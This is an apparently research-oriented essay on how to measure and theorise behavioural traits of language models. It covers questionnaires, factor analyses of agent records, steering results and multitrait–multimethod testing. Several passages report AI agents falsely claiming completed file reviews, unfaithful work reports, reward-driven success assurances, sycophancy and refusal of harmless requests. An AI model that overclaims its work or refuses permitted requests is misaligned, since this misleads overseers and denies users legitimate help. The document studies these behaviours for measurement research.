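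A habit of agreeing or disagreeing regardless of the statement would produce scores like these. It would also make responsiveness and boldness move in opposite directions, and models' scores on the two did correlate at −.63. The other two sizeable correlations, −.64 between deference and guardedness and .43 between responsiveness and deference, also have the signs this habit would produce. It can't be the whole explanation, since one general habit would give one factor, not five. Contreras acknowledges that agreement may have inflated the consistency of his scales, but judging by the key, it may also have created some of the links between them.

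The scenarios help little. Contreras compared models' ratings with their choices in scenarios on the same topics and found an average correlation of −.067, so two ways of asking about the same tendency ranked the models in unrelated orders.

### Self-description against rated behaviour

To see how the models behave, Contreras wrote 20 everyday requests, four for each factor. One asks when the Roman Empire fell, which tests whether a model says more than it needs to. In another, a user plans to boil an expensive steak for 20 minutes. Each model answered each request five times, giving 2,500 replies. Three AI judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated the replies on all five factors, though none rated a model from its own developer. In addition, 151 people rated a sample of 300 replies.

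| Factor | Self-report and people | Self-report and AI judges | People and AI judges | Self-report and people, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 | .26 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 | −.18 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 | −.18 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 | .14 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 | .71 |
| Average | .09 | .13 | .51 | |

People and AI judges largely agreed about how the models behaved, but the models' descriptions of themselves didn't match either group's judgments. For example, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rated itself slightly less guarded than the average model, while people rated it 1.9 standard deviations more guarded.

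The last column corrects for unreliability. Random error in two measures weakens the correlation between them, so a low correlation can mean that the measures are noisy and not that the traits are unrelated. The correction, which Charles Spearman published in 1904, is

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that isn't random error. For the human ratings, Contreras split each model's ratings into two random halves and correlated the halves across models. Half the ratings give a noisier score than the full set, so he adjusted the correlation, r, with the formula 2r ÷ (1 + r). For instance, halves that correlate at .45 give a reliability of .62, the figure he reports for guardedness.

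Verbosity ratings had a reliability of .31. The self-reports were almost perfectly repeatable, so the highest correlation that could be expected was about √.31, or .56. The observed correlation of .40 is 71 per cent of that ceiling, which gives the corrected figure of .71. For guardedness the ceiling was about .78, but the correlation was slightly negative, so noisy ratings can't explain that result.

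The correction removes random error but not a bias that the raters share. It also adds no information, so an uncertain correlation stays uncertain. The 95 per cent interval for verbosity, for example, ran from −.18 to .70 before any correction.

The verbosity result also depends heavily on one model, GPT-5.4 Nano, which rated itself 3.7 standard deviations below the average and which people rated the least verbose of the 25. In Contreras's standardised scores for each model, self-ratings and people's ratings correlate at about .35, a little below the .40 he reports. Without GPT-5.4 Nano, the correlation falls to about .1. Self-reported verbosity also did not predict how many words a model wrote (.12). Verbosity may be a real exception, and Contreras found some support for this when he analysed each request separately, but the evidence is thin.

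The responsiveness row has a different pattern. Self-reports tracked the AI judges at .53 and people at only .18, although judges and people rated the same models and agreed at .59. If one trait lay behind all three scores, with loadings a for self-report, b for judges and c for people, then

self-report and people = a × c ≥ (a × b) × (b × c)

because b² can't exceed 1. The right-hand side is about .32, so .18 is lower than a single trait would allow. With 25 models the shortfall could still be chance, and the direct comparison of .53 with .18 was only just significant (p = .04), with no adjustment for having five factors to test.

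Contreras checked whether judges and self-reports both favoured long or heavily formatted replies. Controlling for length, formatting and exclamation marks raised the correlation from .53 to .67. He suggests that post-training may have given the judges and the other models a shared idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like. If so, an AI judge and a self-report are not the independent methods that Campbell and Fiske asked for. That's a concern for most of the steering and fine-tuning studies, which also relied on models to score behaviour.

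Contreras concludes that the gap is a property of self-report, since he derived his constructs from models, not people. But the models may have had a habit of agreeing, so for at least some factors the questionnaire may not have captured a consistent self-description at all. Either way, asking a model is not a good way to find out how cautious it is.

### Choices in four settings

*Your LLM, Your Style* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies models through their choices rather than their self-descriptions. Each of its 3,200 scenarios offers two sensible courses of action, one more cautious or controlled than the other. In one scenario, six bags of groceries are mixed up in a kitchen, and the model either sorts them or leaves them until it needs something. The scenarios cover 20 behavioural patterns, including organisation, financial risk, yielding to pressure and acting rashly when upset.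 They come in four settings, in which the model decides for itself, gives everyday advice, advises on a task or carries the task out.

Liu and colleagues chose their 20 patterns from human questionnaires rather than deriving them by factor analysis. They used model behaviour only to measure the patterns. On average, the share of choices a model made in a pattern's direction differed by 22.7 percentage points from its questionnaire score for that pattern. The gap was widest, at 47.5 points, for acting rashly when upset, where models often described themselves as more impulsive than their choices were.

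Within one setting, a model's profile across the 20 patterns was stable, with a correlation of .93 between two halves of the scenarios. Between settings, the average correlation was .76. The two advice settings matched best (.89), while the setting where the model decides for itself matched the task settings less well (.63 on average).

These correlations compare each model with itself across settings, so they are less informative than they look. If every model avoids fraud and tolerates some social awkwardness, each model's profile will look similar in every setting, even if the model that gives the most cautious advice is the most reckless when carrying out tasks. A link in a network usually concerns how models differ from each other, so it would be more useful to measure whether the same models rank highest in each setting.

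The steering results are better evidence that something carries over between settings. Liu and colleagues found directions in seven models by contrasting written reasons for the two options in scenarios where the model decides for itself. They tested the directions on a separate set of scenarios. Without steering, the models chose the less cautious option 21 per cent of the time. Adding the direction raised the rate to 83 per cent, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 10 per cent. The difference between adding and subtracting the direction was 80 points in the original setting, 72 and 74 points when the models gave advice, and 67 points when they carried out tasks.

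They also found that a model can make the same choice for different reasons. When they steered Llama-3.1-8B with a direction taken from written reasons, it left the groceries in their bags because that felt "more spontaneous and flexible". With a direction taken from written answers, it made the same choice but claimed not to be in the mood to unpack. Across the 20 patterns, the two kinds of direction had an average cosine of only .37. Constructs built from choices alone would miss this difference. Flexible and apathetic models would get the same score on organisation, yet we'd expect them to differ elsewhere, for instance in how thoroughly they check their work.

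### Traits in recorded work

Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, collected 345,667 published records of AI agents at work instead of writing scenarios. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. The team discarded unsuitable records, sampled from the rest, and analysed 27,803 records from 80 models on 12 kinds of task, including software engineering, science and customer dialogue.

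The researchers turned each record into 318 numbers. Of these, 211 described actions, such as how often the model planned and how often planning followed analysis. These came from labels that GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, gave to every step. The other 107 came from a dictionary program that counts words of various kinds, such as pronouns or expressions of certainty. The researchers then subtracted the average effect of each task and of each harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions.

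A feature stayed in the analysis only if it passed three tests. Two halves of a model's records on one task had to agree on the feature, models had to differ on it in similar ways across tasks, and at least 10 per cent of its remaining variation had to lie between models. The first test left 179 features and the second left 118, so about a third of the features that were stable within a task were not stable across tasks. Seventy-nine passed all three tests. Factor analysis of the action features gave two factors, and a separate analysis of the language features gave four.

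| Factor | What a high-scoring model does | Correlation with task success | Correlation with release date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | States its next move at almost every step | .38 | .42 |
| Deliberate | Analyses each result before acting again | .06 | −.24 |
| Talkative | Writes full sentences instead of terse notes | .00 | −.36 |
| Responsible | Uses words such as "we", "you" and "please" | −.31 | −.68 |
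| Energetic | Narrates its own checking, with cheerful interjections | −.20 | −.53 |
| Absolutist | Uses many negations and words such as "always" | −.11 | −.06 |

Zhao and colleagues checked the factors by repeating the whole analysis with one kind of task left out each time. The two action factors reappeared every time, with a congruence of at least .97. Most of the language factors also held up, but the congruence for "absolutist" fell to .61 without software engineering, and the factor had no match at all without dialogue. This shows that most of the factors don't depend on any single kind of task. It's a weaker result than a prediction, because nobody used a model's scores on 11 kinds of task to predict its behaviour on the twelfth. The cross-task test comes closer, but Zhao and colleagues used it to choose the features, so those features were bound to do well on it.

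The factors barely matched the models' own descriptions. Zhao and colleagues paired four of them with human traits, for instance "energetic" with extraversion, which correlated at .07. The largest correlation among the pairs was .20, between "responsible" and agreeableness, and it had the wrong sign. Zhao and colleagues call this a gap between knowledge and action, but part of it may come from how the factors were named. A model that writes "let me check" and "Great, I can see" need not resemble an extravert, and a model that often writes "please" need not be responsible in any ordinary sense.

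The labels used for the action factors are also unreliable. A person independently labelled 56 of the steps, and their agreement with GPT-OSS-120B, adjusted for chance, was .30, where 1 is perfect. Agreement was .22 for planning and .14 for reasoning, the categories behind "planful" and "deliberate". The labels also depend on what a model writes down. Almost every OpenAI model scored below average on "planful", but OpenAI withholds most of its models' private reasoning, so those models may plan without the record showing it.

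### Why factors are not yet a theory

Factor analysis can only group the behaviours it is given. Many of the features behind "planful" measure nearly the same thing. They include the share of actions that are planning, the share in the early, middle and late parts of the record, and the chance that planning follows analysis, evaluation or another plan. A model that plans at every step necessarily scores high on all of them. A strong factor was therefore likely from the start, so it is less impressive that the two action factors explain 78 per cent of the variation. Contreras's questionnaire had no statements about planning several steps ahead, so planfulness could not have appeared in his results.

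The choice of models matters just as much. Dropping OpenAI's four models, for example, changed the results for verbosity. A factor can also disappear when models change. Older models score much higher on "responsible" than newer ones, so a study of only this year's releases would have less variation in that trait and might not find the factor.

Trait names imply more than the scores support. A model scores higher on Contreras's guardedness scale if it agrees that it spends more time on likely outcomes than on rare dangers, which most people would call the opposite of guarded. "Talkative" measures sentence form, not how much a model writes.

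Even a well-measured factor doesn't explain why the behaviours it groups are correlated. Suppose disclaimers and offers of help always rise together. Raters may have rewarded both, the Assistant may resemble a fussy, eager character, or both behaviours may depend on one internal direction. All three explanations predict the same factor, but they differ on what happens if a developer tells raters to penalise disclaimers but not offers. If rater rewards caused the correlation, disclaimers should fall while offers stay the same. Under the other two explanations, offers should fall too. Factor loadings from last year's models can't distinguish the three explanations.

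Zhao and colleagues go beyond their data in this way when they conclude that planfulness "directly aids task success". Newer models are more planful and probably more capable. If success correlated with release date at .6, holding date constant by partial correlation would reduce the correlation between planfulness and success from .38 to about .18, and change the one between "responsible" and success from −.31 to about +.17. The .6 is a guess, but the example shows how easily the sign of a correlation can depend on a variable that the factor analysis left out.

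### Relations that a theory has to explain

These studies can offer a list of candidate constructs and of relations that need explaining. One is the relation between refusing and hedging, both of which we'd expect caution to produce in people. In Contreras's data, statements about refusing loaded mostly on the guardedness factor and statements about disclaimers mostly on the verbosity factor, and the two factors correlated at only .06. That fits the account based on training, in which safety training raises refusals while human ratings discourage hedging. These data are only self-descriptions, though, so someone still needs to check the result against what models do.

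Contreras wrote 20 statements about sycophancy, meaning agreement with users against the model's own judgement, and those he kept were spread over four of the five factors. Sycophancy may therefore not be a single trait in models' self-descriptions, even though Mukherjee and colleagues found that trained sycophancy spreads in a regular way from one subject to another. A theory would have to explain why sycophancy looks like a single tendency in behaviour but not in questionnaire answers.

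In the agent records, the factor scores that Zhao and colleagues list for 78 models show a correlation of about −.5 between "planful" and "responsible". Models that announce their plans tend not to write "we" and "please". Zhao and colleagues analysed actions and language separately and don't discuss this link. Release date explains part of it, since newer models score higher on one factor and lower on the other, but the correlation is still about −.3 with release date held constant. They suspect that training for agent work rewards terse, planned execution over conversation. If so, the correlation should be strong in models with a lot of that training and weak or absent in models with little, regardless of release date.

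## Writing the network down

Training, persona accounts, internal representations and observed behaviour can all suggest links between traits. Others can test these links only if the researcher writes them down precisely. The researcher defines each construct by what a model does, decides what the construct describes (a set of weights, say, or the Assistant), and gives each link a sign and a source. They also mark links on which sources disagree, because testing them can favour one source over another. Freiesleben would do all this before building any benchmark. In his diagram for reasoning, a "+" marks an expected positive relation and a "~" marks expected independence.

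Four constructs will serve as an example: sycophancy, verbosity, refusal of harmless requests, and false claims of success.

### Defining each construct by behaviour

A good definition lets two people independently give the same transcript the same score. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) offers one for false claims of success. An agent overclaims when its final response reports something that its own transcript contradicts, such as reading a file it never opened. Scorers don't have to guess what the agent intended or judge the quality of its work.

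Smyth and colleagues gave 12 models five file-review tasks. The models left at least one file unopened in 67.9 per cent of runs. In 52.8 per cent of those runs they claimed the review was complete, and in another 27.5 per cent they did not mention the unopened files.

How honest a model looks relative to others depends on whether silence counts as a false claim. Grok-4.6 explicitly claimed a complete review in 9.8 per cent of its incomplete runs, the lowest rate among the 12 models, compared with 59.0 per cent for Claude Opus 5. But Grok-4.6 said nothing about the gap in another 65.9 per cent, while Opus 5 always either claimed completeness or admitted the gap. If silence counts, Opus 5 has the lowest rate and Grok-4.6 the fifth lowest. That choice could also change any correlation between false claims and another trait.

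The overclaiming rate also depends on which runs are counted. Over all runs, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 overclaimed about equally often (39 and 36 per cent). Over incomplete runs alone, the rates were 73.6 and 59.0 per cent. The gap is wider there because Fable 5 finished more reviews, so a rate over all runs reflects thoroughness as well as honesty.

A broader definition gives a different construct. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24 per cent of 435 reports from real programming sessions. Their categories include faulty technical explanations, which an agent might give out of ignorance, so a network built on their definition would include a predicted link with ability.

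The word "verbosity" also has several meanings. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a collection of human ratings, measures length relative to what the prompt asked for. Answering a yes-or-no question with "yes" is succinct, while restating the question and explaining the answer is verbose. Contreras's verbosity factor instead covered disclaimers, preambles and offers of help.

Careless scoring can create a false link between traits. In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026), a judge scores sycophancy from 0 to 100, and refusals are recorded separately. If refusals scored 0 instead, models that refuse a lot would look less sycophantic by definition. Refusals are also short, and an agent that refuses a task can't lie about finishing it, so low sycophancy could appear linked to short answers and honesty. Using the same judge for two traits can also create a false link. *The Granularity Gap* (2026)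 reports a correlation of .40 between sycophancy and untruthfulness in Gemini models, but one judge gave both scores in a single call, which may have raised the correlation.

These definitions avoid the worst of those problems:

| Construct | What the researcher counts |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | How often the model endorses a mistake that the user has stated, among replies that aren't refusals |
| Verbosity | How much longer an answer is than the request needed, among requests the model answers |
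| Refusal of harmless requests | How often the model declines requests that independent raters judged harmless |
| False claims of success | How often the final report claims completion, among tasks the model attempted and left incomplete |

### What a construct belongs to

"Opus 5 is verbose" could describe the weights, the Assistant, the model in one piece of software, or a series of checkpoints saved during training. A correlation between verbosity and false claims means something different in each case.

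| The construct belongs to | What varies | What a positive correlation means |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Models, each averaged over many prompts and personas | Models that write more in any role also make more false claims |
| The Assistant | Models, each under its default prompt | Chatbots whose usual character is wordier make more false claims |
| One model in a context | Tasks, instructions or software | Where this model writes more, it makes more false claims |
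| A family of checkpoints | Stages of training | Both behaviours rose or fell together during training |

The last row needs care because any two behaviours that rise steadily through training will correlate, even if they are unrelated. Comparing the changes between successive checkpoints is safer than comparing the levels.

The effects of a model's software are easy to mistake for traits of the model. In tests by Smyth and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 delegated work to subagents (helper agents it starts itself) in 61 of 100 runs, while Opus 5 apparently did so only when asked. The likely reason, according to a user's bug report that they cite, is that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, adds an instruction against delegating for Opus 5 only. If so, the difference comes from the product. Smyth and colleagues ran each commercial model in its developer's own tool, which is closer to real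 use but makes the effects of the model and its software hard to separate. They ran the four open-weight models in one tool, so differences among those four are easier to attribute to the models.

The choice can even reverse the sign of a link. Wang, Zou and Wu (2026), in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, found a sycophancy direction in each of three Qwen3.5 base models. Adding it while the smallest model answered turned 87.7 per cent of its independent answers sycophantic. They also added the direction while training the models on sycophantic replies, then removed it. The largest model's sycophancy rate was then 53.5 percentage points lower than after the same training without the direction. Their explanation is that the added direction helped the model fit those replies, so training put less sycophancy into the weights. The direction is therefore linked positively to sycophancy in the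 steered model and negatively in the trained weights.

### Which models count as separate cases

A correlation across models describes some population of models, and Sühr and colleagues leave open what that population is. Some researchers select a few well-known models, others analyse thousands, and specialised models, such as those for writing code, might form a class of their own. Models also change so fast that Sühr and colleagues consider whether the field needs methods that work without a defined population. Until such methods exist, a researcher can at least state the population beside each link in the network, for example "chat models released in 2026, one per base model".

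The words "one per base model" matter because models can share a base. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) sorts 21 public models with the Llama-7B design into six families, each descended from a separately trained base. Shared ancestry is not always public. For example, the same tests suggest that a leaked model from the French company Mistral was not independent of Meta's Llama 2. *LLM DNA* (2025) reconstructs a family tree from behaviour alone and groups models from the same series together.

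Choosing models from different developers doesn't fully solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time in one collection of models and 60 per cent in another, about double the baseline rates or more. Agreement was higher between models that shared a developer or an architecture, and between more accurate models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at .74 to .82, against roughly .1 to .3 among human forecasters. These are errors of knowledge, so models may overlap less on traits such as verbosity, but that isn't a safe assumption.

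Developers also train models on text that other models wrote, a practice called distillation. It can pass on traits that nobody can see in the text. As *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes, Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model to love cats and had it continue number sequences. A student model trained on those numbers showed the same preference. The effect is most reliable when teacher and student start from the same model, though a broad enough set of questions can transfer it between different ones. The cause is in dispute. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) argues that the student learns a direction like the teacher's, while *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that uses few computing resources. Either way, two models that learned from one teacher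 may share a trait for reasons unrelated to the theory under test.

The cost of ignoring relatives is easy to estimate. Suppose n models come in families of m, and relatives correlate at ρ₁ on one trait and ρ₂ on another. For testing whether the traits are related, the number of independent models is effectively

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ₁ × ρ₂)

If 40 models come from eight families of five, and each of two traits has a within-family correlation of .8, the effective sample size is about 11. A correlation between the traits would have to reach about .60 to be statistically significant, compared with .31 for 40 independent models. Repeated runs don't increase the effective sample size because, as Lin points out, 1,000 replies from one model are not 1,000 participants.

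### Links across models, within a model and under intervention

Even with the population fixed, a statement such as "verbosity goes with false claims" could describe differences between models, differences within one model across situations, or what happens in one model when someone changes its verbosity.

Here are invented figures for three models. Each cell gives the average report length and the share of incomplete tasks reported as complete.

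| Model | Easy tasks | Harder tasks | Hardest tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 words, 30% | 150 words, 40% | 200 words, 50% | 150 words, 40% |
| B | 200 words, 20% | 250 words, 30% | 300 words, 40% | 250 words, 30% |
| C | 300 words, 10% | 350 words, 20% | 400 words, 30% | 350 words, 20% |

Within each model, report length and false claims correlate at +1, since both increase with task difficulty. Across the three models' averages, the correlation is −1, perhaps because the wordier models use their extra words to list what they left undone. Pooling all nine cells gives −.32, which matches neither correlation.

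Neither correlation shows what would happen if a developer trained model C to write half as much. False claims might stay as common if the training removed padding, but they would probably become more common if it removed the list of unfinished work.

A link measured within a model can also differ between models. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) had 13 models play characters and correlated each character's agreeableness with its sycophancy. The correlation was .80 in Granite 3.3 2B, .01 in Qwen 3 0.6B and −.20 in Gemma 3 1B.

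The result of an intervention can depend on how researchers measure the second trait. Wang and colleagues tested whether making a model less sycophantic would make it refuse more harmful requests. In their largest model, adding the sycophancy direction during training cut sycophancy by 62.0 per cent compared with ordinary fine-tuning, but refusals of plainly worded requests rose by only 2.1 per cent. In the smallest model refusals fell, and random directions sometimes did as well as the sycophancy direction. When the user pressed the model to comply, though, the largest model refused 41.1 per cent more often than after ordinary fine-tuning. An entry for this link should therefore specify that the requests were made under pressure.

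### An illustrative network of four constructs

The network below is an illustration, and its signs are based on argument rather than findings. It describes the Assistant, with one model per base model, and its links hold across models. A "0" means the source predicts no relation, a blank means it makes no prediction, and "+/−" means the sign depends on whether training rewarded or penalised length.

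| Pair | Human theory | Training pressures | Persona account | Discriminating? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, verbosity | 0 | +/− | | Yes, once the length pressure is known |
| Sycophancy, refusal of harmless requests | − | 0 | − | Yes: training against the other two |
| Sycophancy, false claims | 0 | + | + | Yes: human theory against the other two |
| Verbosity, refusal of harmless requests | 0 | 0 | | No |
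| Verbosity, false claims | 0 | +/− | | Yes, once the length pressure is known |
| Refusal of harmless requests, false claims | − | 0 | − | Yes: training against the other two |

The human column uses HEXACO, a personality theory whose six traits are meant to be largely separate and include honesty-humility. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) uses it to propose three kinds of sycophancy, driven by warmth, approval-seeking and avoidance of conflict. All three include flexibility, the tendency to give way, which is part of agreeableness, so sycophancy fits most naturally under that trait. Talkativeness falls under extraversion, and lying under low honesty-humility. Refusing harmless requests suggests low flexibility and too much prudence, which is part of conscientiousness.

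**Sycophancy and verbosity.** Human theory predicts no relation, because agreeableness and extraversion are separate traits. Raters who reward both agreement and length would push the two up together, while the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues found to penalize long answers would push them apart. The persona cell is blank because nobody has measured whether flatterers in a base model's text are long-winded. *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025) found that the sycophancy direction in the internal representations of small Llama and Qwen models was closest to extraversion, which hints at a positive link.

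**Sycophancy and refusal of harmless requests.** People who give way easily turn down fewer reasonable requests. Persona accounts predict the same of an eager-to-please character, and Hunter and colleagues' finding that training for cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests suggests the same. On the training account, sycophancy comes from preference ratings and refusal from safety training, so the two should be unrelated. Wang and colleagues' finding of only a small change in refusals of direct requests is consistent with this, although their requests were harmful. This prediction of no link is the least secure entry in the table. If raters also mark down refusals, the training account predicts a negative link too, and the pair no longer distinguishes the two accounts.

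**Sycophancy and false claims.** HEXACO separates agreeableness from honesty, so human theory predicts no relation between sycophancy and false claims. A character who tells people what they want to hear would also do so when reporting on finished work. Training predicts a positive link wherever a grader sees only the final message, because graders like both agreement and good news. Yang and colleagues cite a model, trained to simulate an agent's environment, that learned to insert assurances of success because they raised its judge's scores. But they also cite a test in which one strong judge preferred persuasive replies with no content in less than 1 per cent of comparisons. The link should therefore be limited to models whose graders could not check the work. It isn't true by definition, because the prompts that Smyth and colleagues used contain no user opinion to echo.

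Human theory and the training account both predict, for different reasons, that verbosity is unrelated to refusal of harmless requests, so confirming this would favour neither. The entry is still a useful check on the measures, because a strong correlation would suggest that the scoring rule for one trait is also picking up the other.

**Verbosity and false claims.** Training on ratings from people who like long, assured reports would increase both. A penalty on length could reverse the sign of their correlation, as Lamparth and colleagues found for stated confidence. They argue that removing one bias from a reward shifts the pressure onto correlated biases. Their result concerns stated confidence, so this entry extends it to false claims by analogy.

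**Refusal of harmless requests and false claims.** An official who turns people away out of excessive care rarely signs for files he hasn't read, and neither does a character like him, so both accounts predict a negative correlation. On the training account, the two behaviours have separate causes. Smyth and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that graders may rate a report that admits gaps below one that claims completeness, and safety training has no obvious bearing on false claims. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed both behaviours. It refused all three code reviews, apparently because of security safeguards, and claimed complete coverage in 22 of its 40 remaining runs, none of which was complete. A single model that shows both does not rule out a negative correlation.

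No single pair of traits separates the persona account from both rivals, but three pairs together do. The persona account predicts that sycophancy correlates negatively with refusal and positively with false claims, and that refusal correlates negatively with false claims. Human theory predicts the same two negative correlations but no correlation between sycophancy and false claims. The training account predicts only the positive correlation.

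Predictions that two traits are unrelated are the hardest to test. If researchers observed a correlation of exactly zero among 11 independent models, the 95 per cent interval would run from about −.6 to .6, which doesn't rule out a substantial link. Narrowing it to between −.2 and .2 would take nearly 100 independent models, probably more than exist. Interventions make these predictions easier to check, because researchers can train as many copies of a model as they can afford, though the result then applies only to that model.

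### Keeping human links out of the names

The name "sycophancy" led to agreeableness being listed in the human column of that table before anyone collected data. That was deliberate, and the column heading shows it. The danger is that a trait's name can also suggest links that no heading marks. *Gotta Catch them all* calls each kind of sycophancy "a testable hypothesis, not a psychological claim", but a reader who sees a model's habit called "conflict avoidance" will still expect the model to be anxious.

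One safeguard is to write down, beside each name, everything the word implies about a person. Each implication either goes into the table as a prediction from human theory or gets crossed out. For example, "lying" implies intent and a general disregard for the truth. Smyth and colleagues' term, "overclaims completion", implies neither, which is a good reason to use it.

Another check is to replace the trait's name with a code and reread the argument. "This model lies about its work, so don't trust it with secrets" sounds reasonable, but "This model scores high on B4, so don't trust it with secrets" holds only if B4 is linked to leaking secrets, and the network above has no such link.

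A trait's name also needs to change when its definition does. If one group measures verbosity relative to the request and another counts disclaimers, both should put the measure in the name. As Freiesleben argues, revising a link changes the construct's meaning, so a researcher who deletes or reverses a link should give the network a new version number. Otherwise, readers might mistakenly compare "sycophancy" across versions.

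## Testing the network and revising it

A written network predicts relations between constructs, but researchers can only correlate measures of them, and Campbell and Fiske show how this can mislead. Suppose a theory predicts that trait A correlates strongly with trait B and not at all with trait C. A researcher measures A and B with questionnaires and C by watching what people do, and both predictions come true. This may be only because A and B were measured the same way and C was not. Campbell and Fiske therefore wanted researchers to test their measures before testing their theory.

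### The multitrait–multimethod matrix

According to Trochim, in *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, they offered their table of traits and methods partly because the nomological network came with no practical method. For the example network, a researcher could measure each construct in three ways:

- Self-report: the model rates statements such as "I tell users when I haven't finished a task".
- Scored behaviour: the researcher applies the counting rules in the construct's definition to transcripts.
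- Human rating: people read other transcripts from the same model and rate the construct.

Different people should rate different constructs. In 1920 the psychologist E. L. Thorndike found that ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated at .63 with ratings of their voices, presumably because a good overall impression raised both. Someone who finds a chatbot's reply polished may likewise rate it as honest.

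Four constructs and three methods give 12 scores per model and 66 correlations. Twelve of these compare two measures of the same construct. These are invented figures for those twelve:

| Construct | Self-report and behaviour | Self-report and human rating | Behaviour and human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | .10 | .15 | .50 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .45 | .75 |
| Refusal of harmless requests | .15 | .20 | .65 |
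| False claims of success | .05 | .10 | .55 |

Refusal passes if the researcher uses only behaviour and human ratings, which correlate at .65. If refusal's largest correlation with any other construct is .25 when both scores come from behaviour, .30 when both come from raters, and .15 when the methods differ, then .65 is well above all of these, so the two measures share something specific to refusal.

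The training and persona accounts both predict a positive link between sycophancy and false claims. The table below gives the correlation for every combination of methods, again with invented figures.

| | False claims: self-report | False claims: behaviour | False claims: human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy: self-report | .60 | .05 | .10 |
| Sycophancy: behaviour | .00 | .30 | .20 |
| Sycophancy: human rating | .05 | .25 | .45 |

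Self-reported sycophancy correlates at only .10 with sycophantic behaviour, but at .60 with a self-report about something else. A researcher with only the questionnaires would see the .60 correlation and think both accounts had passed. The questionnaires are probably measuring a shared habit, such as admitting to faults or denying them. Contreras found a similar gap between self-report and behaviour in real models.

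The two cells that combine behaviour with human rating, .20 and .25, are the best evidence about the link. If the two methods share no errors, we can use Spearman's formula to correct these correlations for unreliable measures. The methods agree at .50 on one construct and .55 on the other, so we divide the geometric mean of the two cells, .22, by √(.50 × .55). The result is about .43, so there may be a moderate link, but we found no evidence of it in the questionnaires.

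The same thing happens with people. Campbell and Fiske describe a study that interviewed 57 people about their fathers, bosses and peers. Attitudes to father and boss correlated at .64, which suggests a general attitude to authority. But attitudes to peers, who have no authority, correlated just as strongly with both. And attitudes to the boss measured in the interview correlated at −.10 with attitudes to the boss measured on a checklist.

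When two methods give conflicting results about a trait, Campbell and Fiske list three possibilities: neither method measures it, only one does, or the trait is not a single thing. If scored behaviour and human ratings of sycophancy conflicted, for instance, endorsing false beliefs and praising bad work might be separate habits rather than one trait.

### Apparent traits that come from the answer format

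Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, measured how much of the difference between models comes from the way they answer. They gave 56 post-trained models, 46 open and 10 commercial, a 300-item Big Five questionnaire that 20,993 people had also taken. About half its items are reversed, so a neurotic person agrees with "I worry about things" and disagrees with "I keep my cool", while a respondent who simply prefers high numbers agrees with both. Meyer and colleagues write an answer x as

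x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

where m is the middle of the scale, θ is the trait, b is the bias towards one end of the scale and ε is noise. For items like "I worry about things" k is +1, and for reversed items it is −1. If we average each respondent's answers to the two kinds of item, the covariance between the averages is

variance of b − variance of θ

The correlation between the averages is therefore negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait and positive if they differ mainly in bias. For neuroticism it was −.82 in people and +.68 in models. Bias accounts for (1 + ρ) ÷ 2 of the variation that is not noise, where ρ is this correlation, so its share was 9 per cent in people and 84 per cent in models. Across all five traits, the share was 9 to 16 per cent in people and 81 to 90 per cent in models. Five models gave every item the same number, but the correlations for models stayed positive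 when these five were excluded.

Meyer and colleagues then added 24 tests of attitudes to risk, some of which ask the respondent to choose between gambles. A gambling task has the same problem if the risky option always has the same label. If that label is B, a model that tends to pick B will look like a risk-taker. Across all 29 tests, the share of reversed items correlated at −.95 with the models' apparent consistency (−.41 in people). On tests where nearly every item ran the same way, Cronbach's alpha was .85 to .96, which researchers would normally take to indicate a solid trait. On balanced tests it was around zero, and on one task it was −.52. Contreras's questionnaire scores every statement on a factor in the same direction, so it is the kind of test that produces these high values.

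Some models leaned towards the low end of the scale, so the bias was not simply a habit of saying yes. It persisted in stronger models, falling only slightly with size among the open ones. The commercial models matched the typical person's bias on agreeableness and conscientiousness but had about twice as much on openness and extraversion.

These percentages describe differences between models. If all models had about the same level of a trait, bias would dominate the differences even though every model had the trait. The study also had no hypotheses fixed in advance, and many items, such as one about liking parties, presuppose a body. Meyer and colleagues therefore have strong evidence that an answer format can create apparent traits, but they leave open whether models have stable dispositions that a better test would find.

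About half the questionnaire statements in the example network should be reversed. Behavioural tests can also be biased if the model chooses between labelled options, because it may favour one label, so the sycophantic option should be A as often as it is B. Open-ended replies avoid this problem. Meyer and colleagues also suggest reversing the answer scale on half the items, which would take less work than rewriting them, but nobody has tested this.

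### How little 25 models can show

Even with good measures, correlations across models are imprecise. To find the uncertainty in a correlation r from n models, we convert it to

z = ½ ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r))

which has a standard error of 1 ÷ √(n − 3). With r = .30 and n = 25, z is .31 and its standard error is .21. The 95 per cent interval for z runs from −.11 to .73. Converted back, the interval for the correlation is −.11 to .62. The data are compatible with a strong link and with a slightly negative one.

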